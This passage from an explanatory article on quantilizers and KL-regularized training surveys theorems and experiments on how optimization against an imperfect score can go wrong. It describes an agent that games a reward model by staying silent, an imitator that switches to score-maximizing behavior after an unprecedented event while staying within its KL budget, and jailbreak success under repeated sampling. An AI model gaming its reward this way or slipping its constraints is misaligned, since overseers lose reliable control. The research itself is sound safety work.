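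Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It penalizes a predictor heavily for giving a tiny probability to something the person does, but barely penalizes it for giving a tiny probability to something the person never does. The predictor therefore learns to cover what people do without learning to rule out actions people never take.

The main theorem concerns an idealized predictor, *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every possible computer program that could be generating the data. It gives a program of length L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler explanations count for more, and it shifts weight toward programs that predict the data well. Let E be an event that has never happened before. The theorem states that once E occurs, some policy scores as close to the maximum as one likes while staying within a limited KL divergence of the imitator. In bits, the limit is the combined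 length of:

- a program for the score;
- a program that recognizes E;
- a program for a number that combines the target score with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far;
- a small constant for the instructions that join these together.

Call this total B. The proof pairs each program that predicts what people do with another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the person will maximize the score. The second program is at most B bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2⁻ᴮ times the first program's. Because the two make the same predictions until E happens, earlier observations don't change their relative weights. When E happens, at least a 2⁻ᴮ share of the imitator's prediction goes to maximizing the score. If B is 30, that share is about one in a billion, and an agent that maximizes the score can follow this part of the prediction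 while diverging from the imitator by at most 30 bits.

The humans in the data may never have behaved this way, and the limit is the same however safe they are. An agent with nothing urgent to do could imitate people for years without using any of its KL allowance, then change its behavior when something new and easy to describe happens.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data affects Cohen and colleagues' limit only indirectly, because more data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. They compare the simplest new event in a person's second month of life with the simplest new event in their last month. The later event takes only slightly longer to describe.

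They prove that the length of the shortest description of any unprecedented event still to come grows over time more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, even the logarithm of a logarithm. For example, reaching step one trillion is unprecedented when it happens, but "step one trillion" is a very short description. Wherever the data end, some later step number has a short description relative to its size. They see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

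No real system performs Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their negative results. The theorem also shows only that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, and a real agent would still have to find it. The harm also depends on the assumption that near-maximal scores are bad.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model is vulnerable in a similar way by training an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had not been further trained for chat, played the student and also served as the teacher's base policy. A second model rated how positive each student reply was from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process).

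The usual practice is to apply a fixed penalty for each token's departure from the base model. The team could not make this work, because the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, of either 10 or 20 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) They ran three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

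The agents learned to stay silent as the teacher, because this tended to make the student silent too, and an empty student reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After that, the base model also gave further silence a high probability, so continuing added little divergence. Agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewarded replies. Agents with 10 nats achieved the silence less reliably.

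GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. In every comparison, it usually preferred the policy that had moved less far from the base model.

| Comparison | Less optimized policy judged better | Less optimized policy judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

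When the conversation was twice as long but the total budget was unchanged, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore a poor sign of safety, because an agent can diverge once to change course and then continue with little further divergence.

A ratio of 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They inferred that the agent's behavior was further from that of the people behind the data than from the model's. This is a guess, because they did not count such conversations in the training data. Silence was harmless, and its simplicity did not result from its high score, so the experiment does not test the part of the theory that links high scores with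 simple policies. It does support the claim that training can amplify simple behavior that an imitator merely fails to rule out.

### What carries over to quantilizers

Cohen and colleagues state the theorem for limits on KL divergence, not for quantilization, which they call a closely related method. But a step in their proof limits the probability ratio for every sequence of actions, not only the average. After E, the imitator gives each sequence at least 2⁻ᴮ times the probability that the near-maximizing policy gives it. That policy therefore obeys the quantilizer's cap whenever q is 2⁻ᴮ or smaller. By Taylor's optimality theorem, the quantilizer then scores at least as well as that policy.

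The cost bound still holds in this case, but it limits harm relative to the imitator. In a new situation, the imitator may have a catastrophe rate of 2⁻ᴮ even if the person's rate is zero. A designer who puts the person's rate into the bound would then underestimate the risk.

The danger depends heavily on q. If B is 30 and the imitator gives the near-maximizer no more than the guaranteed share, about one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 acts on it at most about one time in ten million. A quantilizer with q small enough for a one-in-a-trillion goal could act on it every time. So could a quantilizer that makes five successive choices at q = 0.01, because together those choices can multiply a probability by up to ten billion.

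### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a more cautious one from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. The cautious imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

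Suppose there are only two possible actions, and three models give the first action probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and the second 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The imitator takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and it asks for help the other 20% of the time. In an unfamiliar laboratory, the models might give the first action probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The imitator then takes each action only 10% of the time and asks for help the other 80%.

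If the set is broad enough, it includes the true model of the person at every step, with a probability as close to one as the designers choose. Each minimum is then no higher than the person's real probability for that action, so an agent that stays within a given KL divergence of the imitator stays at least as close to the person. The same reasoning works for a quantilizer. Its probability for an action is at most 1/q times the imitator's, and so at most 1/q times the person's, which means it gives zero probability to an action the person would never take. The bound on expected harm again applies relative to the people whose safety the designers have checked.

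The need for help is greatest on new tasks, where plausible models disagree most. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubed probability of asking for help has a finite sum over all time steps, so requests eventually become rare. But the result still allows a probability of 1/√t at step t, which means about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. A person asked about an unprecedented experiment may not know what to do either.

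The remedy has a more serious drawback for unprecedented goals, because the imitator never makes an action likelier than the person does. Its base success rate p is therefore at most the person's own, and a rare goal needs at least as large a ratio as before. If even one plausible model considers a brilliant idea very unlikely, the imitator gives the idea that model's low probability, which reduces p further. The method makes a learned base distribution safer by removing the extra ability that designers hoped to get from it. Designers can still have it imitate experts instead of people in general, as long as real experts are available to answer.

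Nobody has built such an imitator for a language model, and how to approximate one is an open question, according to Cohen and colleagues. Several separately trained models might stand in for the set, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. They describe their proposal as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and acknowledge that it may limit what a superhuman system could achieve.

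### Greater ability without selection

An imitator may also surpass people without any selection of its outputs. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system that only imitates human goals and ways of thinking could become superhuman by running many copies in parallel that share information very quickly. Discoveries that individual people rarely make might be much more common with such a system, even at q = 1.

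The paper treats this as a danger because ordinary human self-preservation or moral flaws could do serious harm when combined with superhuman abilities. Most people never cause a catastrophe partly because they lack the power to, so their behavior under ordinary conditions is a poor basis for estimating ε for a thousand fast copies working together.

Bengio and colleagues would instead train a system to explain human behavior and assign explicit probabilities to competing explanations. They argue that this system, which they call a Scientist AI, could help design experiments without pursuing goals of its own. It could also estimate the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

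A quantilizer's designers could use such a system to improve the base distribution before selection. If it blocked 99% of the catastrophic plans and few others, ε would fall by a factor of about 100. The designers could then make q 100 times smaller with the same bound, a gain of between six and seven bits of selection. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-trillion goal, with a base catastrophe rate of one in a billion, the bound would fall from 1,000 to 10. The system would have to miss fewer than one in a thousand catastrophic plans to bring the bound below 1, where it starts to limit the probability of catastrophe.

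## The case for assuming more about the hidden cost

Filtering out dangerous plans strengthens the guarantee by lowering the catastrophe rate of the base distribution. Designers could also strengthen it without changing the distribution, by learning how the harm is spread across it. The cost bound allows for every possible spread, including one in which the plans that reach the goal are the same plans that cause catastrophes. Designers who could rule out that case could select much more strongly.

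For the one-in-a-trillion goal, with a base catastrophe rate of one in a billion, the bound on the probability of catastrophe was 1,000. Suppose the designers also know that catastrophes are at most 1,000 times as common among successful plans as among plans in general. A quantilizer that draws only successful plans then causes a catastrophe at most one time in a million, however rare success is.

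Taylor's optimality theorem allows that designers might improve on quantilization by assuming more about the hidden cost. According to a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, quantilization is unbeatable if designers know only that a base policy's expected loss under that cost is limited. The commenter considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, since ordinary chatbot training already uses a KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting point.

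### An average error and an adversary

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize for it. Taylor's January 2016 post gives the example of a paperclip factory. A factory that makes more paperclips is generally more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely large number is probably doing something the owner would hate.

To formalize this, let V(a) be the true value of an action and U(a) its score. The designers know only that the score is accurate on average over the base distribution:

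Σ γ(a)·|U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k.

The agent decides whether to act and with what probabilities. An adversary then chooses V to make the result as bad as possible within this limit. The adversary never sets V above U, because that would help the agent and use up some of the permitted error. It therefore puts all the error into hidden cost on the action the agent favors most, which gives the k/q in a quantilizer's guarantee.

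### Carey's theorems

The worst case is milder if the designers can exclude some value functions. Carey worked out the effects of different restrictions. He writes the true value as the score plus a *hidden reward*, I, which is the hidden cost with its sign reversed. The demonstrators' average hidden reward is at least −k. In the table, c is a limit that the designers know, and it is zero or greater.

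| Hidden reward of any action | Guaranteed value | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer: E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q | A quantilizer |
| Never below −c | Maximizer: max U − c; imitator: E_γ[U] − k | The better of these two |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitator: E_γ[U] − k; all others: none | Imitation |

Taylor's original theorem is the top row with c = 0, where no action has a hidden benefit. Allowing even small benefits pushes the best q towards imitation. For the trading agent from the first section, with k = 2, the figures are:

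| Largest possible hidden benefit, c | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 5.53 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.15 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 3.06 |
| 13 or more | 1 | 2.91 |

The guarantee falls because beneficial actions can now offset more harm in the demonstrators' average. If most actions have a hidden benefit of 1, a few can be far more harmful without bringing the average below −2.

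When losses have a limit but benefits don't, quantilizing is a poor compromise. A quantilizer discards some actions, and the adversary can put all the hidden benefits on those and the maximum loss, c, on every action the quantilizer keeps. The quantilizer then loses c, as a maximizer would, but scores lower. In the trading example, the maximizer guarantees 100 − c and the imitator guarantees 2.91, so maximizing is better if no action can do more than about 97 of hidden harm. The crash does 1,000 of hidden harm, so here the designers should choose imitation.

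Carey states this theorem too strongly. He claims that no strategy can beat either guarantee, but one is usually higher than the other. His proof supports the weaker claim in the table, that no strategy can beat the higher one.

Taylor's theorem requires a ceiling on the hidden benefit, but for the hidden cost, a limit on the average is enough. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* mistakenly wrote that the safety guarantee requires a ceiling on each action's hidden cost, and Jermyn replied that he doubted useful ceilings exist.

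### Butterfly effects

Carey thinks that for a fully general, autonomous task, hidden rewards have no useful limit in either direction. *When to use quantilization* cites Taylor's discussion of "butterfly effects", the enormous consequences that an ordinary action can have through a long chain of events. For example, a trader who keeps her money in cash might lend it to a friend, who starts a company that develops a vaccine. MIRI also says that quantilizers do badly in cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

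Suppose that keeping money in cash, which 10% of traders do, has a hidden benefit of 1,000, and that trading on original research, which 4% do, has an extra hidden cost of 2,500. These cancel out across the base distribution, since 0.10 × 1,000 = 0.04 × 2,500. But the 0.1-quantilizer trades on research 40% of the time and never keeps cash, so it loses an extra 1,000 on average. The adversary can multiply both numbers by a million without changing the demonstrators' average, so no strategy except imitation has any guarantee.

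Taylor's Goodhart version avoids this by limiting the average size of the errors instead of their net total. A hidden benefit then counts as an error and cannot offset a loss elsewhere. But if butterfly effects are large, the limit, k, must also be large. The two effects above add 200 to k, which lowers the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee by 2,000, so the guarantee still holds but is worthless.

The adversary's arrangement is also an odd model of butterfly effects. These effects are hard to foresee, so they should have little to do with an action's score. If they are independent of the score, selecting actions by score does not change the average hidden reward. Independence is a reasonable assumption for an agent that predicts the next day's prices. It is less reasonable for an agent that can trace long chains of events and is scored on how they end, because such an agent would select for some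 of the effects that people produce only by accident.

### Targeted impact

Targeted-impact quantilization, which requires the agent to have a low impact only within some chosen domain, also assumes something about where harm occurs. For example, the designers might want a drug design that transforms medicine but leaves the laboratory's computers and staff undisturbed.

Jermyn wrote that he could not follow the argument for assuming more about the hidden cost. As he understood Taylor's paper, the condition at the end of the section on targeted impact is exactly the same as the one for ordinary quantilizers, so it appears to produce the same algorithm. He could not see where any improvement came from and asked readers for a clearer explanation.

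His difficulty is real. An agent that samples from the same top fraction of the same distribution behaves the same way whatever its designers call the domain. The designers may be able to justify a smaller q if ordinary actions rarely do harm in that domain, but the multiplier is still 1/q.

The designers could gain from a different rule that applies the cap to effects on the protected domain instead of to whole actions. Suppose the agent always submits a drug design that a person would submit once in a trillion times, so the probability ratio for that action is a trillion. If people use the laboratory's computers normally 99.9% of the time, and the agent does so every time, the ratio for normal computer use is only about 1.001. The cost bound then limits harm through the computers to about the human level. It places no useful limit on harm from the drug, so the designers have to be right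 that the drug is safe or find another way to test it.

### Letting uncertainty set q

In January 2023, Jeremy Gillen proposed a method in which the designers don't choose q by hand. His agent has a probability distribution over each policy's value instead of a single score. It also has a measure of how reliable those distributions are, which the designers get by testing them on policies with known outcomes.

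The method runs in three steps:

1. On average over the base distribution, the designers limit how surprising the true values can be, given the agent's stated probabilities.
2. The agent considers every value function that is consistent with this limit.
3. It chooses the distribution over policies whose expected value is highest under the worst of these functions.

An agent that knows more about the value of its policies can select more strongly among them. Gillen illustrated this with 40 invented policies, and his optimal distributions had q values of 0.63, 0.36, 0.1 and 0.02. In many cases the optimal distribution is an ordinary quantilizer. In others, the agent also excludes the highest-scoring policies because it is too unsure of their value. Gillen later described the agent as roughly quantilizing by a lower bound on each policy's value. A policy worth between 55 and 65 then ranks above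 one that averages 100 but might be worth −500.

The reliability measure comes from machine learning, where a *generalization bound* limits a system's average error on new cases that resemble its training data. These bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites one that capped a digit-recognition system's error at about 16%, when the estimated true error was 1.8%. A loose bound reduces performance but not safety. A more serious limitation is that the bound applies to the average case, so the factor of 1/q returns when the agent selects unusual cases.

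### When to cut off the top scores

Designers who know exactly how errors are distributed can do better still. They can calculate the expected true value at each score and take an action at the score where that value is highest, without randomizing.

Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 99% of actions, the score is off by a small random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% have an error that is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50. The expected true value at each score is then:

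| Score | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.37 |
| 3.8 | 2.79 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.01 |

Up to a score of 3.8, expected true value rises with the score. Above that, a high score is increasingly likely to come from a large error. A quantilizer that kept every action scoring above 3.8 would keep about 0.5% of actions, but 93% of those would have large errors, and their average true value would be about 0.2. Excluding the highest-scoring actions is clearly right here, and for designers who know this much, it also answers Altair's question about the upper end of the distribution.

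Gillen warned that the best percentile can be sensitive to small mistakes about these distributions, especially the distribution of true values. In the example, suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1 but the designers think it is 1.5. They calculate that the best score is about 5.25 and expect a true value of about 4.3, but they get 0.23, less than a tenth of what was available. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the standard deviation is 1.5 and they think it is 1, they choose a score of 3.8 and get 3.4 instead of 4.3.

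A team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, studied such cases in 2023. Benjamin Kolb, a member of that year's camp, later wrote a plan for a follow-up project, *Scalable Soft Optimization* (Kolb, 2025), to test quantilization in reinforcement learning. His agent samples whole courses of action from the base distribution, on the condition that their total reward exceeds a threshold β. He replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve to make training easier. The agent approaches a quantilizer as the curve gets steeper. As β goes to infinity, it approaches the usual KL-regularized agent, the baseline he wants to beat. The simplest implementation caps the reward smoothly at β.

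In this design, a course of action includes events that the agent doesn't control, such as whether a lottery ticket wins. An agent that imitates only high-reward histories may therefore buy tickets because the ticket buyers in those histories were lucky. Kolb plans adjustments for this problem, but the document is a proposal with no experimental results.

### Three limits on departure

Designers can cap the probability ratio, as a quantilizer does, or apply the usual penalty on KL divergence. They can also limit *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average of the squared ratio over the base distribution, minus one. These measures differ greatly in how much they let an agent favor a rare event.

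To compare limits on KL and chi-squared divergence, take a quantilizer with q = 1/e, or about 0.37, that keeps whole actions. It makes each action it keeps e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as under the base distribution. Its KL divergence is log e, or 1 nat, and its chi-squared divergence is q·(1/q)² − 1 = e − 1 ≈ 1.72. If another agent is bound only by one of these limits, how likely can it make an event with a base probability p of one in a billion?

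Let s be the event's new probability. The agent uses the least of its allowance to reach s if it shifts probability only between the event and everything else, and keeps the relative probabilities within each group the same.

- Under the ratio limit, s is at most e·p, which is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹.
- Under the chi-squared limit, (s − p)²/(p(1 − p)) is at most e − 1. Solving for s gives p + √((e − 1)p(1 − p)), or about 4 × 10⁻⁵.
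- Under the KL limit, s·log(s/p) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − p)) is at most 1. Solving this numerically gives s ≈ 0.059, or about 6%.

The gap widens as the event becomes rarer.

| Base probability | Ratio limit | Chi-squared limit | KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0027 | 0.042 | 22% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0013 | 9.5% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3% |

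A KL limit of 1 nat gives little protection against a catastrophe, even one that almost never happens under the base distribution. The highest probability the limit allows, s, depends on the logarithm of the base probability, p, so making the catastrophe a thousand times rarer under the base distribution barely lowers s. The same change lowers s by a factor of about 32 under the chi-squared limit and 1,000 under the ratio limit.

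The weaker limits make sense if the designers know more about the cost. For the ratio limit, they need to know only the average cost over the base distribution. For a chi-squared limit, they also need the cost's variance, because the expected cost can exceed its base average by at most √(chi-squared × variance). For a KL limit, the cost must have a *light tail*, meaning that large costs become rarer at least exponentially fast.

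The same knowledge improves the guarantee of an ordinary quantilizer. The table below gives the largest possible expected cost when the average cost over the base distribution is 2.

| What the designers know about the cost | q = 0.01 | q = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2 | 200 | 2 trillion |
| Average of 2, standard deviation of 2 | 22 | 2 million |
| Exponential distribution with an average of 2 | 11 | 57 |

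The figures in the bottom row are the average cost of the worst fraction q of actions, 2 + 2·log(1/q), so they hold even if the most harmful actions score highest. The best argument for assuming more about the hidden cost is that, if designers could justify the exponential distribution, a quantilizer could pursue a one-in-a-trillion goal with less than 30 times the harm of an ordinary attempt.

### Best-of-n sampling and heavy-tailed error

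*Best-of-n sampling*, a common way to get better answers from a language model, follows the sampling procedure from the first section but keeps only the top draw. An answer that scores higher than a fraction x of all answers becomes n·xⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. If no two answers tie, averaging over x gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n and a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

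| Method | Largest ratio | Chi-squared | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 100 | 49 | 3.6 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 100 | 99 | 4.6 |
| Best of a million | 1 million | 500,000 | 12.8 |

With 100 draws, the probability of a one-in-a-billion event can rise to at most one in ten million. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to the same KL divergence, 3.6 nats, could produce the event about 20% of the time. Two systems with the same KL divergence can therefore have very different worst cases, and the choice of method matters more than the size of the divergence.

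The difference is greatest when the score's errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², for t of at least 1, and errors are independent of true value. Suppose also that an agent's KL divergence from the base distribution is limited to 0.01 nats. The base distribution produces an action with an error above a million once in a trillion times, but the agent can take such actions about once in 1,900 times and stay within the limit. Its average score then rises by about 1,000, while its true value does not improve at all. If it seeks errors above a billion instead, its average score rises by about 600,000. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence gains 0.01 from the errors. If the errors were exponentially distributed with an average of 1, no agent within the KL limit could gain more than about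 0.15 from them.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). With heavy-tailed error, some KL-regularized policies get arbitrarily high reward but no more true value than the base model. With light-tailed error, loosening the penalty can produce high true value. They also measured the tails of existing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found them consistent with light tails.

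In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared one, or adding one to it, and proved that this reduces the harm from optimizing an inaccurate reward. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang and another group showed that best-of-n sampling exploits reward errors when n is too large, and they gave a more cautious sampling method whose guarantee doesn't worsen with more draws. Both results still require good answers to be reasonably common under the base model, so they help with tasks in which a model already succeeds sometimes but don't make a one-in-a-trillion success more likely.

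### Checking the assumptions without data

All these gains depend on facts about rare actions, which ordinary testing seldom reaches. Suppose designers score a million random plans, compare the scores with the true outcomes and find only small errors. If one plan in 100 million has an enormous error, they had about a 99% chance of missing it, so their results would probably look the same whether the errors had a light or heavy tail. If only one plan in a trillion achieves the goal, there are 10,000 plans with enormous errors for every real success. If those errors raise the score, the best-scoring trillionth of plans may not include any successes.

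*Embedded Agency* asks how designers could even estimate the expected error over the base distribution, and notes that deliberate exploitation is especially hard to observe in weak systems. Some adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over, and others arise from the system's own optimization and don't appear until it is powerful enough. The light tails that Kwa and his co-authors found are therefore encouraging about current reward models but weak evidence about a system that searches much harder.

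The comments on *When to use quantilization* discuss a similar problem with teachers whose pay depends on students' test scores. One commenter thought a pass mark would help, because good teachers could expect to pass honestly and would have no reason to teach to the test. The reply was that nobody had shown the gap between test scores and real performance to be limited. Every teacher might exploit the test as far as possible, and then even choosing at random among the teachers who pass would give no protection.

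Gillen accepted that a generalization bound guarantees little about situations that have zero probability in the training data. Designers must then rely on prior beliefs about how similar the new situation is to familiar ones. He hoped that an agent could at least learn to be less certain the further it gets from its training data, which is a much simpler rule than human values. But an agent that followed this rule would stop selecting strongly when an unprecedented goal requires strong selection. Gillen expected the method to limit what systems could do until researchers found much better ways to learn values. Another commenter worried that people would always be tempted to allow a little more optimization.

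Gillen now says that most of what he wrote before mid-2023 doesn't represent his views on the difficulty of alignment. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, he also rejected his earlier belief that a language model would probably stay safe after a little finetuning because it would not have moved far from its starting point. The KL calculation above gives a separate reason to doubt that belief, since a small average departure can include a large increase in one rare behavior.

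Some assumptions about the hidden cost don't depend on sampling. Designers can inspect what a system is connected to and limit the damage it could do, whatever it chooses. For example, a program that searches for mathematical proofs may have no network access and only a verifier to read its output. If the worst it can do is waste a month of computing, c is small in the middle row of Carey's table, and the designers can simply maximize. This works even for an unprecedented proof because the limit on harm comes from the setup, not from experience with similar proofs.

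The same approach is much weaker for a cancer treatment, which is useless until it reaches patients. It is weaker still for advice to the people who supervise a more capable system, because the advice works by changing what they do.

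## Evidence on how rare useful actions are and how often harm comes with them

For a cancer treatment or advice to a supervisor, designers need to know the base success rate, p, and the share of successful base actions that are also catastrophic, h. They don't need these numbers if they can cap the damage by isolating the system.

The four views differ mainly over the values of p and h. If p is one in ten thousand for a valuable discovery, an ordinary quantilizer can pursue that discovery under a useful cost bound, and the range of modest tasks is wider than it looks. If p is one in a trillion, designers have to either raise p, by splitting the work into steps or finding a more capable base distribution, or show that h is small. The evidence on both numbers is indirect.

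### A one-in-ten-thousand move

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a player using Move 37, from the AlphaGo program's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Fan Hui, the European champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, explains on Google Arts & Culture that the program calculated this figure itself. DeepMind had first trained it on thousands of expert games, which gave it something close to a base distribution of human moves.

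To play Move 37 every time, a quantilizer that draws on expert play would need a q of 0.0001, or about 13 bits of selection. At q = 0.01, it would play the move at most one time in a hundred. A q of 0.0001 can multiply the risk of harm by up to 10,000, which is large but manageable. If one human action in a billion caused a catastrophe, the chance that this choice caused one would be at most one in 100,000. So even a move that surprised the world's best players was much closer to ordinary behavior than a one-in-a-trillion goal. But a plan that needs three independent insights, each as rare as Move 37, has a p of one in a trillion.

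The figure is a trained model's prediction, and nobody can put 10,000 professionals in the same position to check it. It also covers only one move, so if other moves would have won the game too, p for a win was higher. People sometimes find such rare moves themselves. Lee Sedol's Move 78 in the fourth game, which DeepMind also rates at 1 in 10,000, helped him win.

### Repeated sampling from language models

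Researchers can estimate p, the probability that a single answer from a language model solves a problem, by drawing many answers and checking each one. At least one of k independent draws succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The average of this probability over a set of problems is the model's *coverage*, or *pass@k*.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that the share of problems solved by at least one draw kept growing as they increased the number of draws over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one draw and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

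These results show that p varies widely between problems. If every fault had a 15.9% chance of repair on each draw, 250 draws would have fixed practically all of them. For a fault that was not repaired in any of the 250 draws, the rule of three gives an upper bound on p of about 1.2%, and p could be zero.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes this growth as a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of draws. For a single problem with success rate p per draw, the chance that all k draws fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average over many problems can shrink as slowly as a power law only if many of them have a very small p. For example, if the share of problems with p below x is proportional to √x, the average failure rate falls roughly as 1/√k, so halving it takes four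 times as many draws.

The set of problems these models can solve therefore grows gradually as q shrinks. Each tenfold cut in q adds some problems and makes the cost bound ten times weaker.

The same paper describes independent work by Hughes and colleagues on *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to give responses that its developers trained it to refuse. The success of repeated attempts followed the same kind of power law. Rare harmful outputs, like rare correct answers, turn up if someone tries often enough. Neither result shows whether harmful outputs and correct answers turn up in the same draws, which is what matters for a quantilizer.

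### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

Designers could use training to raise p if it could make a model solve problems it never solved before. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, it does roughly what a quantilizer does, but without the cap on the probability ratio.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current training does the latter. They compared models before and after *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model receives a reward of 1 if an automatic check accepts its answer and 0 if not. The tests covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 sampled answers per problem. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

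The trained models did better with one draw, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of draws. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Average success on one draw | Problems solved within 256 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

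On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had missed.

A model that generates hundreds of answers may reach a correct number by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest competition problems. The original model had solved seven of these. The team excluded one as ambiguous, and for five of the other six, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which is expected if training mostly favored answers the original model could already produce.

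Six training algorithms gave similar results. Adding a small KL penalty left the success rate on one draw about the same but made the rate within 128 draws much lower. Distillation from a stronger model's written reasoning did expand the set of problems a model could solve.

Later work mostly accepts that coverage can fall but disagrees about why and whether it has to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the fall to polarization, in which training makes success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others. Suppose a model's success rates on two problems go from 30% and 2% to 95% and 0.1%. The average success rate on one draw rises from 16% to about 48%, but the average chance of at least one success in 256 draws falls from almost 100% to about 61%.

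*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 draws. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but as it continued, the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others that it could solve before. Training only on problems with no correct answers in eight attempts raised success within 256 draws above the base model's on difficult tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise claims that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum.

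The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because a model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a nonzero probability, p, of solving it on each draw. If p is 1/256, the chance of at least one solution in 256 draws is 63%. That chance falls to 2.5% if p is one in ten thousand, and to about 0.03% if p is one in a million. Training that makes an "unsolvable" problem solvable may have created a new solution, or it may have raised the probability of one that the model already produced too rarely to be observed.

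Other evidence suggests that the starting probability matters a great deal. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that training was ineffective when the model reasoned too poorly beforehand. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows why this can happen in a simplified theoretical setting for multi-step reasoning. Training succeeds there if the base model picks the right step often enough. If it doesn't, and flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer anyway, training can reinforce the flawed reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a way to stop training from losing solutions the base model already has, but notes that adding new ones still requires other methods, such as distillation, search or tools.

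These experiments all use fairly small amounts of selection. Choosing from 256 draws applies about 8 bits and choosing from 1,024 applies 10, whereas the one-in-a-trillion goal needs 40. The experiments support the idea that a better teacher can raise p, which is a reason to look for a more capable base distribution, though designers would still need separate evidence that the distribution is safe.

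### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics now has examples of successes that no person had achieved. In September 2026, Epoch AI released a test of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them as the most difficult and interesting of the 652 still open on his website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test's design and first results.

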